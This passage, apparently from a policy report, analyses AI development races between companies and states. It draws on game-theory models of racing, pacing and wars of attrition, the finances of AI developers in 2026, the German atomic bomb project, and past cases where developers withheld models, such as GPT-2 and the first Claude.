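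Advocates of racing counter that the opponent may race for reasons of its own. Most of the danger then exists already, and a state that joins in adds a little to it while greatly reducing the chance that its opponent dominates. They also argue that slower development would slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study, and that racing would bring the benefits of AGI sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic and point out that a state can also try to change its opponent's mind through agreements or threats. One proposal is for states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets too far ahead, though such threats could lead to war.

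How a rival responds to restraint depends largely on whether it is racing out of fear or for its own gain, as in the dispute over safety-minded companies. A state that wants AGI for wealth or power may even see another state's restraint as an opportunity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why fear could spread a race, but they don't measure how much of any state's effort actually comes from fear.

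### Trading safety for speed

A rival can respond by cutting precautions, not only by racing or stopping. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

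A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. The cost is the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two are equal when

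s = μ/(en)

If every team chooses this level, no team gains by changing its own. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With more teams, each is less likely to win and bear the extra danger, but the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose A's capability is 0.3 above B's and enmity is 1. B could win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below A's. That is worthwhile for B whenever A's safety is above 0.3, so A must cut its safety to 0.3 to keep B from trying. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, A could keep its safety at 0.6.

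Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that the whole range of capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

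Greater enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak gambles on low safety, and a leader that sees a close rival has to lower its own safety to stay ahead. Private knowledge can be more or less dangerous than shared knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both teams know both capabilities.

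More teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The model is useful for showing how a safer developer's lead protects everyone, and how quickly a close rival removes that protection. But all the teams choose their level of safety once, at the same time, so none can see a rival slow down and slow down in response. The finding about information therefore applies to information about how strong the teams are, not about what they are doing.

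### Stopping when the rival can see it

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can respond to each other. They advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While either continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep using it without risk. Each firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is.

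Once its rival has stopped, a firm should keep developing only while development raises its later profits proportionally faster than the hazard rate, which is the rate at which it risks losing all of them. If development raises those profits by 30 percent a year and the hazard rate is 20 percent a year, the firm continues. It stops once the hazard rate passes 30 percent.

A firm might believe throughout the race that its rival is about to stop. This is a version of the fixed-rival assumption in which the rival stands still instead of racing on regardless. The firm is always too optimistic about profits because it expects its next step to put it ahead. It stops only when even a step ahead that its rival doesn't match would no longer justify the hazard.

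Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, competition never carries the technology further than this mistaken firm would take it alone. Suppose firms A and B have both reached that point. If A stops, B will stop too, because a firm alone at that point prefers to stop. A can therefore end the race by stopping, without any agreement, and it does better to end the race than to continue alongside B. If A wrongly assumed that B would continue regardless, it would see no use in stopping.

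Also, the technology always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. In one of the paper's examples, development enlarges the market that a firm can win at a rate of 30 percent per unit of time. When the firms are level, it also increases a firm's share at a rate of 50 percent, for a total of 80 percent. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. It reaches that total, 0.8, after about 3.5 units of time, so the technology never advances beyond that point. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after about 1.9 units. Competition makes the race longer and more dangerous in this example.

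### Slow detection and low trust

This reassuring result depends on B noticing at once that A has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that B finds out only after a random delay. Until then, A's technology stays the same while B's improves, so A loses profits and is still exposed to the disaster B's development could cause.

In their numerical example, profits rise at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own development and fall at 0.25 with its rival's, and firms discount the future at 0.1. The hazard rate is 1, so if the unit of time is a year, a disaster would arrive after one year of racing on average. The following values are multiples of current yearly profit:

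| What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| A stops and B never notices | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first is gambling that its rival will notice and stop too. Because a joint stop is worth so much here, the gamble is worth taking if the rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice. With a longer delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the hazard rate were 0.55 instead of 1, the limit would be six years, since racing would be less dangerous. In general, firms need faster detection when development is more profitable or they are more impatient.

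When detection is faster than the limit, the firms in this example do stop, but each would rather stop second. They may therefore continue past the point where they would have stopped with perfect observation, each waiting for the other to stop first. Faster detection shortens this wait because it reduces the extra profit from stopping second.

Distrust is a more serious problem than delay. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and will never stop, whatever happens. With the numbers in the table and an average delay of two years, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

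- Below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, racing to disaster is an equilibrium, and so is for rational firms to stop immediately.
- Above 17 percent, rational firms may still race for ever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4 percent.

The thresholds are so low because the example assumes that racing is extremely dangerous. Firms need more trust to stop when the danger is moderate. At a hazard rate of 0.55, for example, no equilibrium would allow them to stop unless they put the chance at more than about 44 percent.

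Faster detection can also make things worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If it takes three years on average to detect that a rival has stopped, rational firms can stop together immediately. If it takes one year, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so both wait. At six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and some races end. A modest improvement in monitoring might therefore fail where a large one would succeed.

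Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it mostly helps. Both can be right, because learning that a close rival is strong gives a developer a reason to cut corners, while seeing proof that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. An AI company that publishes impressive test scores but hides its training plans is giving its rivals the more dangerous kind of information.

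### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, and waiting does not make the technology safer. Fudenberg and Koh changed both assumptions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the model of racing and pacing described earlier. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any time, and a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that may grow as that firm moves further above it.

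Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. They can pace by developing at speed g, which keeps them safe forever, or race at speed 1. To compare the two, let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, β the rate at which they shrink when its rival does, and r the discount rate. Above the threshold, the hazard is a constant λ. Current profit is 1, so a stream of profits that grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k).

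If both pace, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β), so pacing is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so racing is worth

R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing pays at least as much when its denominator is no larger than that of racing:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β)

which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With g = 0.4, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. Racing makes profits grow at 20 percent a year and pacing at 8 percent, so both firms prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds the difference of 12 percent a year.

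This condition compares two futures in which both firms do the same thing, so neither firm can use it to decide what to do alone. Suppose A is slightly ahead at the threshold and B is racing to catch up. If A slows to speed g, it avoids the hazard for a while but loses (1 − g)α, or 30 percentage points, of profit growth. If B slowed down too, A would get back (1 − g)β, or 18 points, because B would erode its profits less quickly. But if B keeps racing, A gets nothing back, so it gains from slowing down only if the hazard is above 0.30. If A is not ahead, slowing down doesn't reduce the hazard, because the hazard depends on the leader.

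The two cutoffs put numbers on the three regions described earlier:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Racing only |
| 0.12 to 0.30 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.30 | Pacing, but not racing |

At a hazard of 0.2, the firms are again in an assurance game. Both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A developer that sees its rival racing here may conclude that the rival would race regardless, even though it would pace if it expected the developer to pace too.

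Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.6, they would be 0.08 and 0.20. Pacing also depends on how far safety has fallen behind. If the leader is only a little above the threshold, it can pause while safety and its rival catch up. If it is far above, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so it prefers to keep racing. Two firms that plan to slow down later may therefore both prefer to keep racing when the time comes.

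How much hidden progress weakens pacing depends on the hazard. In this version of the model, only deployed models earn profits or create danger, and a firm that secretly breaks away keeps its lead even if its rival races from then on. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 0.25, these are the longest delays between development and deployment at which pacing remains an equilibrium:

| Hazard rate | Longest delay that allows pacing |
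|---|---|
| 0.12 | None |
| 0.15 | 1.0 year |
| 0.20 | 2.9 years |
| 0.25 | 5.9 years |
| 0.30 or more | Any delay |

If the rival responds at once when a firm breaks away, a hazard of 0.12 is enough to sustain pacing, because the firm gains nothing over a joint race. If the response takes a year, the hazard has to be at least 0.15. A firm can therefore benefit from letting outsiders track its internal models, since this gives its rival less reason to fear a hidden lead.

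### How much each incentive contributes

These models identify incentives but do not measure them. Gan tries to measure them in a calibrated model of three competing laboratories (November 2026). The calibration follows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, laboratories working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that laboratories working at that speed would put half their computing power into capability research.

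One more month of development leaves more time for safety research. Gan calculates how much that month would reduce the total hazard, and how large the reduction would have to be for a laboratory to accept the delay. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 percentage points per month, which has three parts:

| Reason to avoid a month's delay | Reduction in hazard required |
|---|---|
| The laboratory prefers earlier profits | 0.25 points |
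| It bears only a third of the hazard its own speed adds | 0.50 points |
| It could lose the commercial prize to a rival | 7.5 points |

If the three laboratories chose a common speed to maximise their joint payoff, only the 0.25 points would remain. They would slow down together, so none would lose the prize through delay, and they would take the whole hazard into account when choosing the speed. Development would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

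The contest for the prize seems to explain nearly everything partly because of Gan's method. He chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, without observing how strongly customers reward early arrival. The 7.5 points are what remains after subtracting the effects of impatience and the shared hazard. The calculation shows that those two alone could not produce such a fast race under these assumptions, but it does not show that the contest in the actual market is this strong.

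The contest's share of the catastrophe risk also depends on which incentive Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that full coordination would bring. If he first makes each laboratory count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other, since a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take more risk for the same prize. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44 percent.

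In Gan's model, laboratories race harder when they have more competitors. If the prize and each laboratory's other interests stay the same, two laboratories devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50 percent and four devote 95 percent, the most the model allows. This agrees with the usual result in *Racing to the Precipice*, although Gan's laboratories compete on speed and keep their spending on safety fixed.

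In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three together, which is almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of the one that a rule binding all three would achieve. An analyst would underestimate the value of restraint by assuming that the rivals would stay at 50 percent, and overestimate it by assuming that they would match the cut.

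When one laboratory slows slightly, its rivals may speed up or slow down. Their chances of winning improve, and a month's head start then adds more to each rival's chance, which is a reason to speed up. But each rival also expects more from the future and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. With three laboratories, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory would keep without it, and speed up if it is less. His baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so rivals do not react to a very small slowdown. With four laboratories, the threshold is eight times.

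Publishing research would change the incentives more. If every laboratory released all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's work would bring the same danger closer for all. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, even without a rule requiring it. But a laboratory that kept some findings private would regain a reason to race, and the model leaves out foreign rivals that could use what the others published.

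### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a disaster matters only because it ends the developers' profits or spoils their success, and the public's losses do not count. The results therefore describe what profit-seeking firms would do, and a hazard low enough to make racing the only equilibrium could still be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the public's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

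Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard rate, but real developers disagree about it. With the cutoffs of 0.12 and 0.30, a firm that believed the hazard to be 0.2 would willingly pace with a rival that shared this estimate. A rival that put the hazard at 0.05 would prefer a joint race, even if it trusted the first firm completely. Better monitoring of each other's conduct would not resolve this disagreement, but shared evidence about the danger might.

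Most of the models are about developing AI rather than releasing it. In *Racing to Ruin*, withholding a finished AI system would not reduce the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues treat building the AI and using it as one event. Developer A already has a finished system, so these results apply more directly to pausing development than to withholding that system.

The results also depend on whether stopping removes the hazard, which it might not do once dangerous models are in wide use. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard persists, the firm should compare its profit growth with the hazard's growth divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. A severe but constant hazard would not stop the race, because the firm would face it either way. A higher hazard could prolong the race, since firms that expect a disaster anyway have little to lose by continuing. If a firm can resume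 after stopping, Fudenberg and Koh's limit on how far the technology goes no longer holds. Threats to resume could sustain a longer race or persuade both firms to stop earlier.

Safety research does not respond to competition in any of the recent models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, and Gan sets the share of computing power that goes to safety instead of letting the laboratories choose it. When he raises that share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing laboratories develop faster and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. These calculations leave out the influence a developer would have if it used a pause to make its rival's AI models safer as well as its own.

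The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have identical prospects and can continue indefinitely. A real developer may depend on investors who could withdraw, or may be so far behind that it gives up. A rival's restraint could then keep that developer in the race by giving it time to catch up, even if it doesn't want to go faster.

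## When the rival runs out of money, fails or gives up

Developer A might hold back, hoping its rival, B, will run out of money or abandon its project before releasing its model. How likely that is depends on what B pays to continue, what it hopes to win, and whether A's restraint makes it easier for B to continue.

### The war of attrition

Economists use the term "war of attrition" for a contest in which each side suffers losses for as long as it stays in, and the last one left wins the prize. Fudenberg and Koh trace the standard version to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who used it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals.

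Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives how fast each side should quit. Suppose the prize is worth V to both A and B, and each pays c a year while it stays in. For A, staying in for another short period dt costs c × dt. If B quits at a rate of λ a year, A has a chance of λ × dt of winning V during that period. In an equilibrium where both sides fight for a while, A must be equally willing to stay or quit, so the cost has to equal the expected gain:

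c × dt = λ × V × dt

which gives

λ = c/V

If B quit faster than this, A would always stay, and B would then do better to quit at once.

If the prize is worth 100 and competing costs each side 10 a year, each side quits at a rate of 10 percent a year. The contest therefore ends at a rate of 20 percent a year and lasts five years on average. In that time each side spends 50, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth.

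Suppose that racing also carries a 3 percent yearly chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The chance that the disaster comes before either side quits is 0.03/(0.20 + 0.03), or about 13 percent. If the disaster would also cost each side a further 100, staying in would effectively cost 13 a year instead of 10. Both sides would quit sooner, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 10 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when one side quits, which isn't true if the winner carries on developing.

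In the model, a developer with a short lead is unlikely to see its rival quit before the lead runs out. If B has a 10 percent chance of quitting each year, the chance that it quits during A's six-month lead is only about 5 percent.

The contest also has equilibria in which one side quits immediately and the other never does. These waste nothing, but the basic model doesn't determine which side quits. In Levin's example, staying in costs each player 1, and the prize is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other. Oddly, the player with less to gain wins two times out of three, because each player's quitting rate has to keep the other indifferent between staying and quitting.

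Levin gets a more sensible result by adding a small chance that a player will never quit. Suppose the prize is worth 200 to A and 100 to B, each pays 10 a year, and each is 5 percent likely to be this stubborn. By Levin's formula, B quits at the start about 78 percent of the time. If the prizes are equal but A is 10 percent likely to be stubborn and B 5 percent, B quits at the start half the time, so a reputation for never giving up is valuable.

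*Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) models a contest in which each player knows what the prize is worth to itself but not to its rival. When the chance of a player having to fight forever is tiny, the player that looks weaker beforehand almost always quits at once, even if it values the prize more. When that chance is larger, the weaker-looking player quits quickly rather than instantly, and players that look nearly equal do fight. Companies in such a contest have an incentive to look determined, so their statements of confidence reveal little. Without special assumptions like Myatt's, prediction is harder still, because the game generally has a continuum of equilibria when both sides have private information (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026, *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*).

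Levin's notes also cover the case where a player will run out of resources on a date everyone knows. It would certainly lose on that date, so it should quit at the start and save its money. A company that is still racing while losing money probably expects to raise more, or to become profitable before its money runs out.

### Who is wearing down whom

In the war of attrition, a side wears down its opponent by staying in the contest, but a developer that withholds its model may strengthen its rival by leaving it the customers.

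Suppose A and B each have 40 in cash. A loses 5 a year and B loses 10, so A can last eight years and B four. If A withholds its model and loses 5 a year of revenue to B, A's losses rise to 10 a year and B's fall to 5, so A can last only four years and B eight. Waiting for B to fail has therefore made A more likely to fail than B. If A also paused development, it would save the cost of training its next model and might last as long as before, but B would still have the extra revenue.

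B could fail for reasons that have nothing to do with A. A third developer might take its customers, or investors might stop lending to it. If B is equally likely to fail whatever A does, its possible failure is hardly a reason for A to withhold. In the earlier expected-value example, withholding reduced the risk of catastrophe by 1.9 percentage points when B was certain to release. With a 20 percent chance that B fails before it can release, the risk is 6.7 percent if A deploys and 4.8 percent if A withholds. Both risks are lower than in the earlier example, but the difference between them is still 1.9 points.

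It also makes withholding more expensive, because users who can't have A's model may wait much longer than six months for a similar one.

### When laggards give up

B might also give up because it is too far behind to win. Economists have studied this in models of patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the reward.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe a race in which a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. Research would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both kept going until the end. If firm 1 starts slightly earlier, it will be the first to have enough experience to expect to break even by continuing, even if firm 2 stays in the race. At that point firm 2 would still expect to lose money by continuing, so it would drop out. Foreseeing this, firm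 2 drops out at the start. Even a tiny head start is enough to cause this, although firm 2 could have made the discovery first by luck if it had stayed in.

This argument fails if firm 2 can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways this might happen. If the research has several stages, a lucky breakthrough in the first may put the laggard ahead. Or firms may see each other's progress only after a delay, so the laggard can catch up before the leader responds. In both cases firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm drops out only when it is far enough behind.

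Two papers by Christopher Harris and John Vickers also found that laggards make little difference. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added uncertainty about how research would go. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap closes.

In practice, competitors that fall behind often try harder instead of giving up. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the example of the race to sequence the human genome. When the company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace. Celera had started as the underdog, but it completed a draft in 2000 and beat the project. In Doraszelski's model, a firm's past research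 continues to improve its chances, so a firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off. As the race goes on, the follower eventually works harder than the leader.

Laboratory experiments support only part of the discouragement theory. *Racing with uncertainty*, a test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model of the same name, found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. A more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), found that players made the most effort on average when tied.

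This gives A a reason to distinguish withholding a model from pausing development. If A withholds its finished model but continues to train the next one, it keeps its lead, and B may be discouraged if it can see how far behind it is. If A pauses development, the gap closes, and B has more reason to try hard. However, runners-up do much better in the AI market than in a patent race. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic, a younger company that had pulled ahead of it in coding tools, while still earning tens of billions of dollars a year.

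### What a failed developer leaves behind

If B goes bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell its model's weights, which are a valuable asset. The buyer might be more or less careful than B. A desperate company or a departing employee might also publish the weights or sell them secretly. B's researchers would find jobs at other developers and take their knowledge with them. Its chips, or the data centres it rented, would go to other users, perhaps at a discount that speeds up the remaining competitors.

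Suppose again that B has a 20 percent chance of failing, but in half of those cases another company buys B's model and releases it. The chance of release then falls only to 90 percent, and the risk if A withholds falls from 6 percent to 5.4 percent, instead of to 4.8 percent.

Another company may already have some of a developer's technology when the developer fails. In April 2026, OpenAI rewrote its agreement with Microsoft, its biggest investor. *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Microsoft kept its licence to use OpenAI's intellectual property, though the licence would no longer be exclusive. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft could probably keep using much of what OpenAI had built.

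B's failure could still help, because a team that breaks up loses time and a buyer may need months to understand what it has bought. If a developer was unusually reckless, moving its staff and equipment to more careful companies could also reduce the danger considerably. But A should treat B's failure as a delay of uncertain length, not as the end of B's model.

### Developers' finances in late 2026

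OpenAI is a good test of whether a leading developer could run out of money, because it depends on outside capital and journalists have reported its finances in detail. In February 2026 it expected to spend $25 billion more than it took in that year, $57 billion more in 2027 and $85 billion more in 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. It did not expect positive cash flow until 2030. In April, Tangermann's *OpenAI in Shambles as IPO Looms* described reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned other executives that the company might be unable to afford future computing contracts unless it grew much faster. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". Myatt's model suggests that a company would have reason to say this whether or not it was worried.

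According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter. It had signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. By December, investors were more worried, and the company had reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking.

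But that lower valuation was still $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If OpenAI could spend all of that and its losses matched the February forecast, the money would last until about autumn 2028 without new investment. That date is very rough because revenue and commitments have both grown since the forecast. Even so, A could not reasonably expect a rival in this position to fail within six months. Over two or three years, a shortage of money could plausibly force such a company to slow down, sell itself or cancel part of its computing.

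The evidence also suggests that competition would be an important cause. In June, The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reported that OpenAI did not need new capital then, but that a price war with Anthropic and Chinese models could change that. The autumn slowdown came largely from a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. If Anthropic had withheld its models from customers during those months, some of those customers would probably have spent more with OpenAI.

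A loss of confidence in one developer can spread to the others. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* links OpenAI's shortfall to a wider fall in technology shares, in which South Korea's main index lost 5.2 percent in a day. Anthropic was in a stronger position because it had just raised $81 billion in its public offering, but its shares at one point fell below the offer price. If investors abandoned AI altogether, A might run out of money along with B. This would slow the race, but not because of A's restraint. A rival such as Google, which can pay for AI out of its other businesses, could keep going for much longer.

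### Why states are harder to exhaust

A state can tax and borrow, and it doesn't need its AI programme to make a profit. If it believes its security is at stake, it may also value the prize far more than any company would. Waiting for such a rival to quit would be very dangerous. Suppose two states each pay 10 a year for a prize worth 1,000 to them. Each then quits at a rate of only 1 percent a year, and the contest lasts 50 years on average. With the same 3 percent yearly chance of disaster, the disaster comes first 60 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent in the example with a prize of 100.

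A state might also rescue a company that private investors had abandoned. Axios reported in July 2026 that a record one-third of American wealth depended on shares tied to AI, which would give the government an economic reason to step in. It would also have a strategic reason, because American companies and officials feared that China would take the lead if the United States alone slowed down. B's bankruptcy could therefore lead to a government project instead of a slower race.

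However, states sometimes abandon projects they could afford, even ones their enemies greatly fear. Their leaders may decide that a technology is too difficult, that it will arrive too late, or that something else matters more.

### The German bomb

The American and British bomb projects began out of fear of a Nazi atomic bomb. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who led the research on plutonium in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew.

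By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. They continued small-scale research but never built the huge industrial plants that a bomb required. The Americans moved from research to production at about the time the Germans gave up.

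The Allies learned this slowly:

| Date | What the Allies knew or said |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German project is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the American project, agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but won't treat this as final |
| June 1944 | The American war secretary describes the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense |
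| November 1944 | Alsos, an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories, finds no German bomb and no prospect of one soon |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies seize the remaining German materials and scientists, which finally satisfies Groves |

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the American project at Los Alamos to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account* (1985), he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. This shocked him, but he stayed because, as he said in an interview published by the National Security Archive, he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. He left only when he learned, towards the end of 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their project long before. The New York Review of Books later traced this news to the Alsos findings in Strasbourg, which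 Groves presumably passed on through James Chadwick, the leader of the British scientists. Security officials forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat may have been the only scientist to leave for this reason. Others told him they wanted to see whether the theory worked, and that debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how the bomb was used. He wrote his account four decades later, and it describes their motives as he understood them. But the project did continue after Germany surrendered, when nobody could still fear a German bomb.

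Groves had reason to be cautious before then, because failing to find a project does not prove that there isn't one, and a mistake could have been catastrophic. But a failed search is still evidence. Suppose the Allies had begun with a 50 percent belief in a serious German project, and a search had an 80 percent chance of detecting such a project. One search that found nothing should have reduced their belief to about 17 percent, and a second, independent one to about 4 percent. Someone could still have argued for continuing at 4 percent because a German bomb would have been terrible. But that argument would justify almost any project against almost any rival, unless the person making it also considered the dangers of the project itself.

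A developer that continues because of its rival should check whether the rival is still racing. It should decide beforehand what evidence would show that the rival had stalled, and what it would do in that case. Otherwise its staff may have other reasons to continue by the time the evidence arrives, as happened in the Manhattan Project. People who did not help start the project might judge the evidence more fairly, since Arthur Compton's fears of a German bomb also supported his request for faster work.

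The analogy has limits. Germany worked on its bomb in secret during a war, whereas AI companies sell their models, so outsiders can often tell within months if a company's models have stopped improving. Internal models are harder to see, and a rival that seems to have stalled may be about to release something much better. The Allies could also look for the large factories that a bomb required, while a data centre used to train a dangerous model may look like any other. There were few other bomb projects besides Germany's, but a developer today has several strong rivals and learns little about the others when one fails.

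The German case does not show that feared rivals are usually weak. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. To check on B honestly, A has to be open to finding that B is further ahead than A thought, as well as that B has given up.

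## What rivals did when a developer held back

AI companies are easier to observe than Germany's bomb project was, because they sell their models and often announce when they are holding one back. Four such decisions since 2019 are documented well enough to show what other developers did next.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI then published larger versions in steps, ending with the full model on 5 November.

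By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them also held back. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built a model of the same size to write and detect fake news, and adopted a staged release like OpenAI's. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own version of the full model, then decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. But on 22 August two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing.

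A model of GPT-2's full size was therefore public after six months, which was eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. Several groups that could have published sooner chose not to, so OpenAI's example probably had some influence, but it took only one group's release to make such a model public. During those eleven weeks anyone could download an equivalent model and no major harm came to light, which is weak evidence that the caution was unnecessary. In November OpenAI reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI also lost little by waiting, because it had no product to sell and the other groups were not competing for its customers.

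### The Claude that came before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots within ten weeks. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

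If Claude was ready as soon as its training finished, Anthropic withheld a capable chatbot from the public for about six to eight months. This may not have slowed OpenAI at all. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot were going round OpenAI before the launch of ChatGPT and added to the pressure to release something. If that is right, Anthropic spurred its rival on by building the model, and withholding it could not undo that effect.

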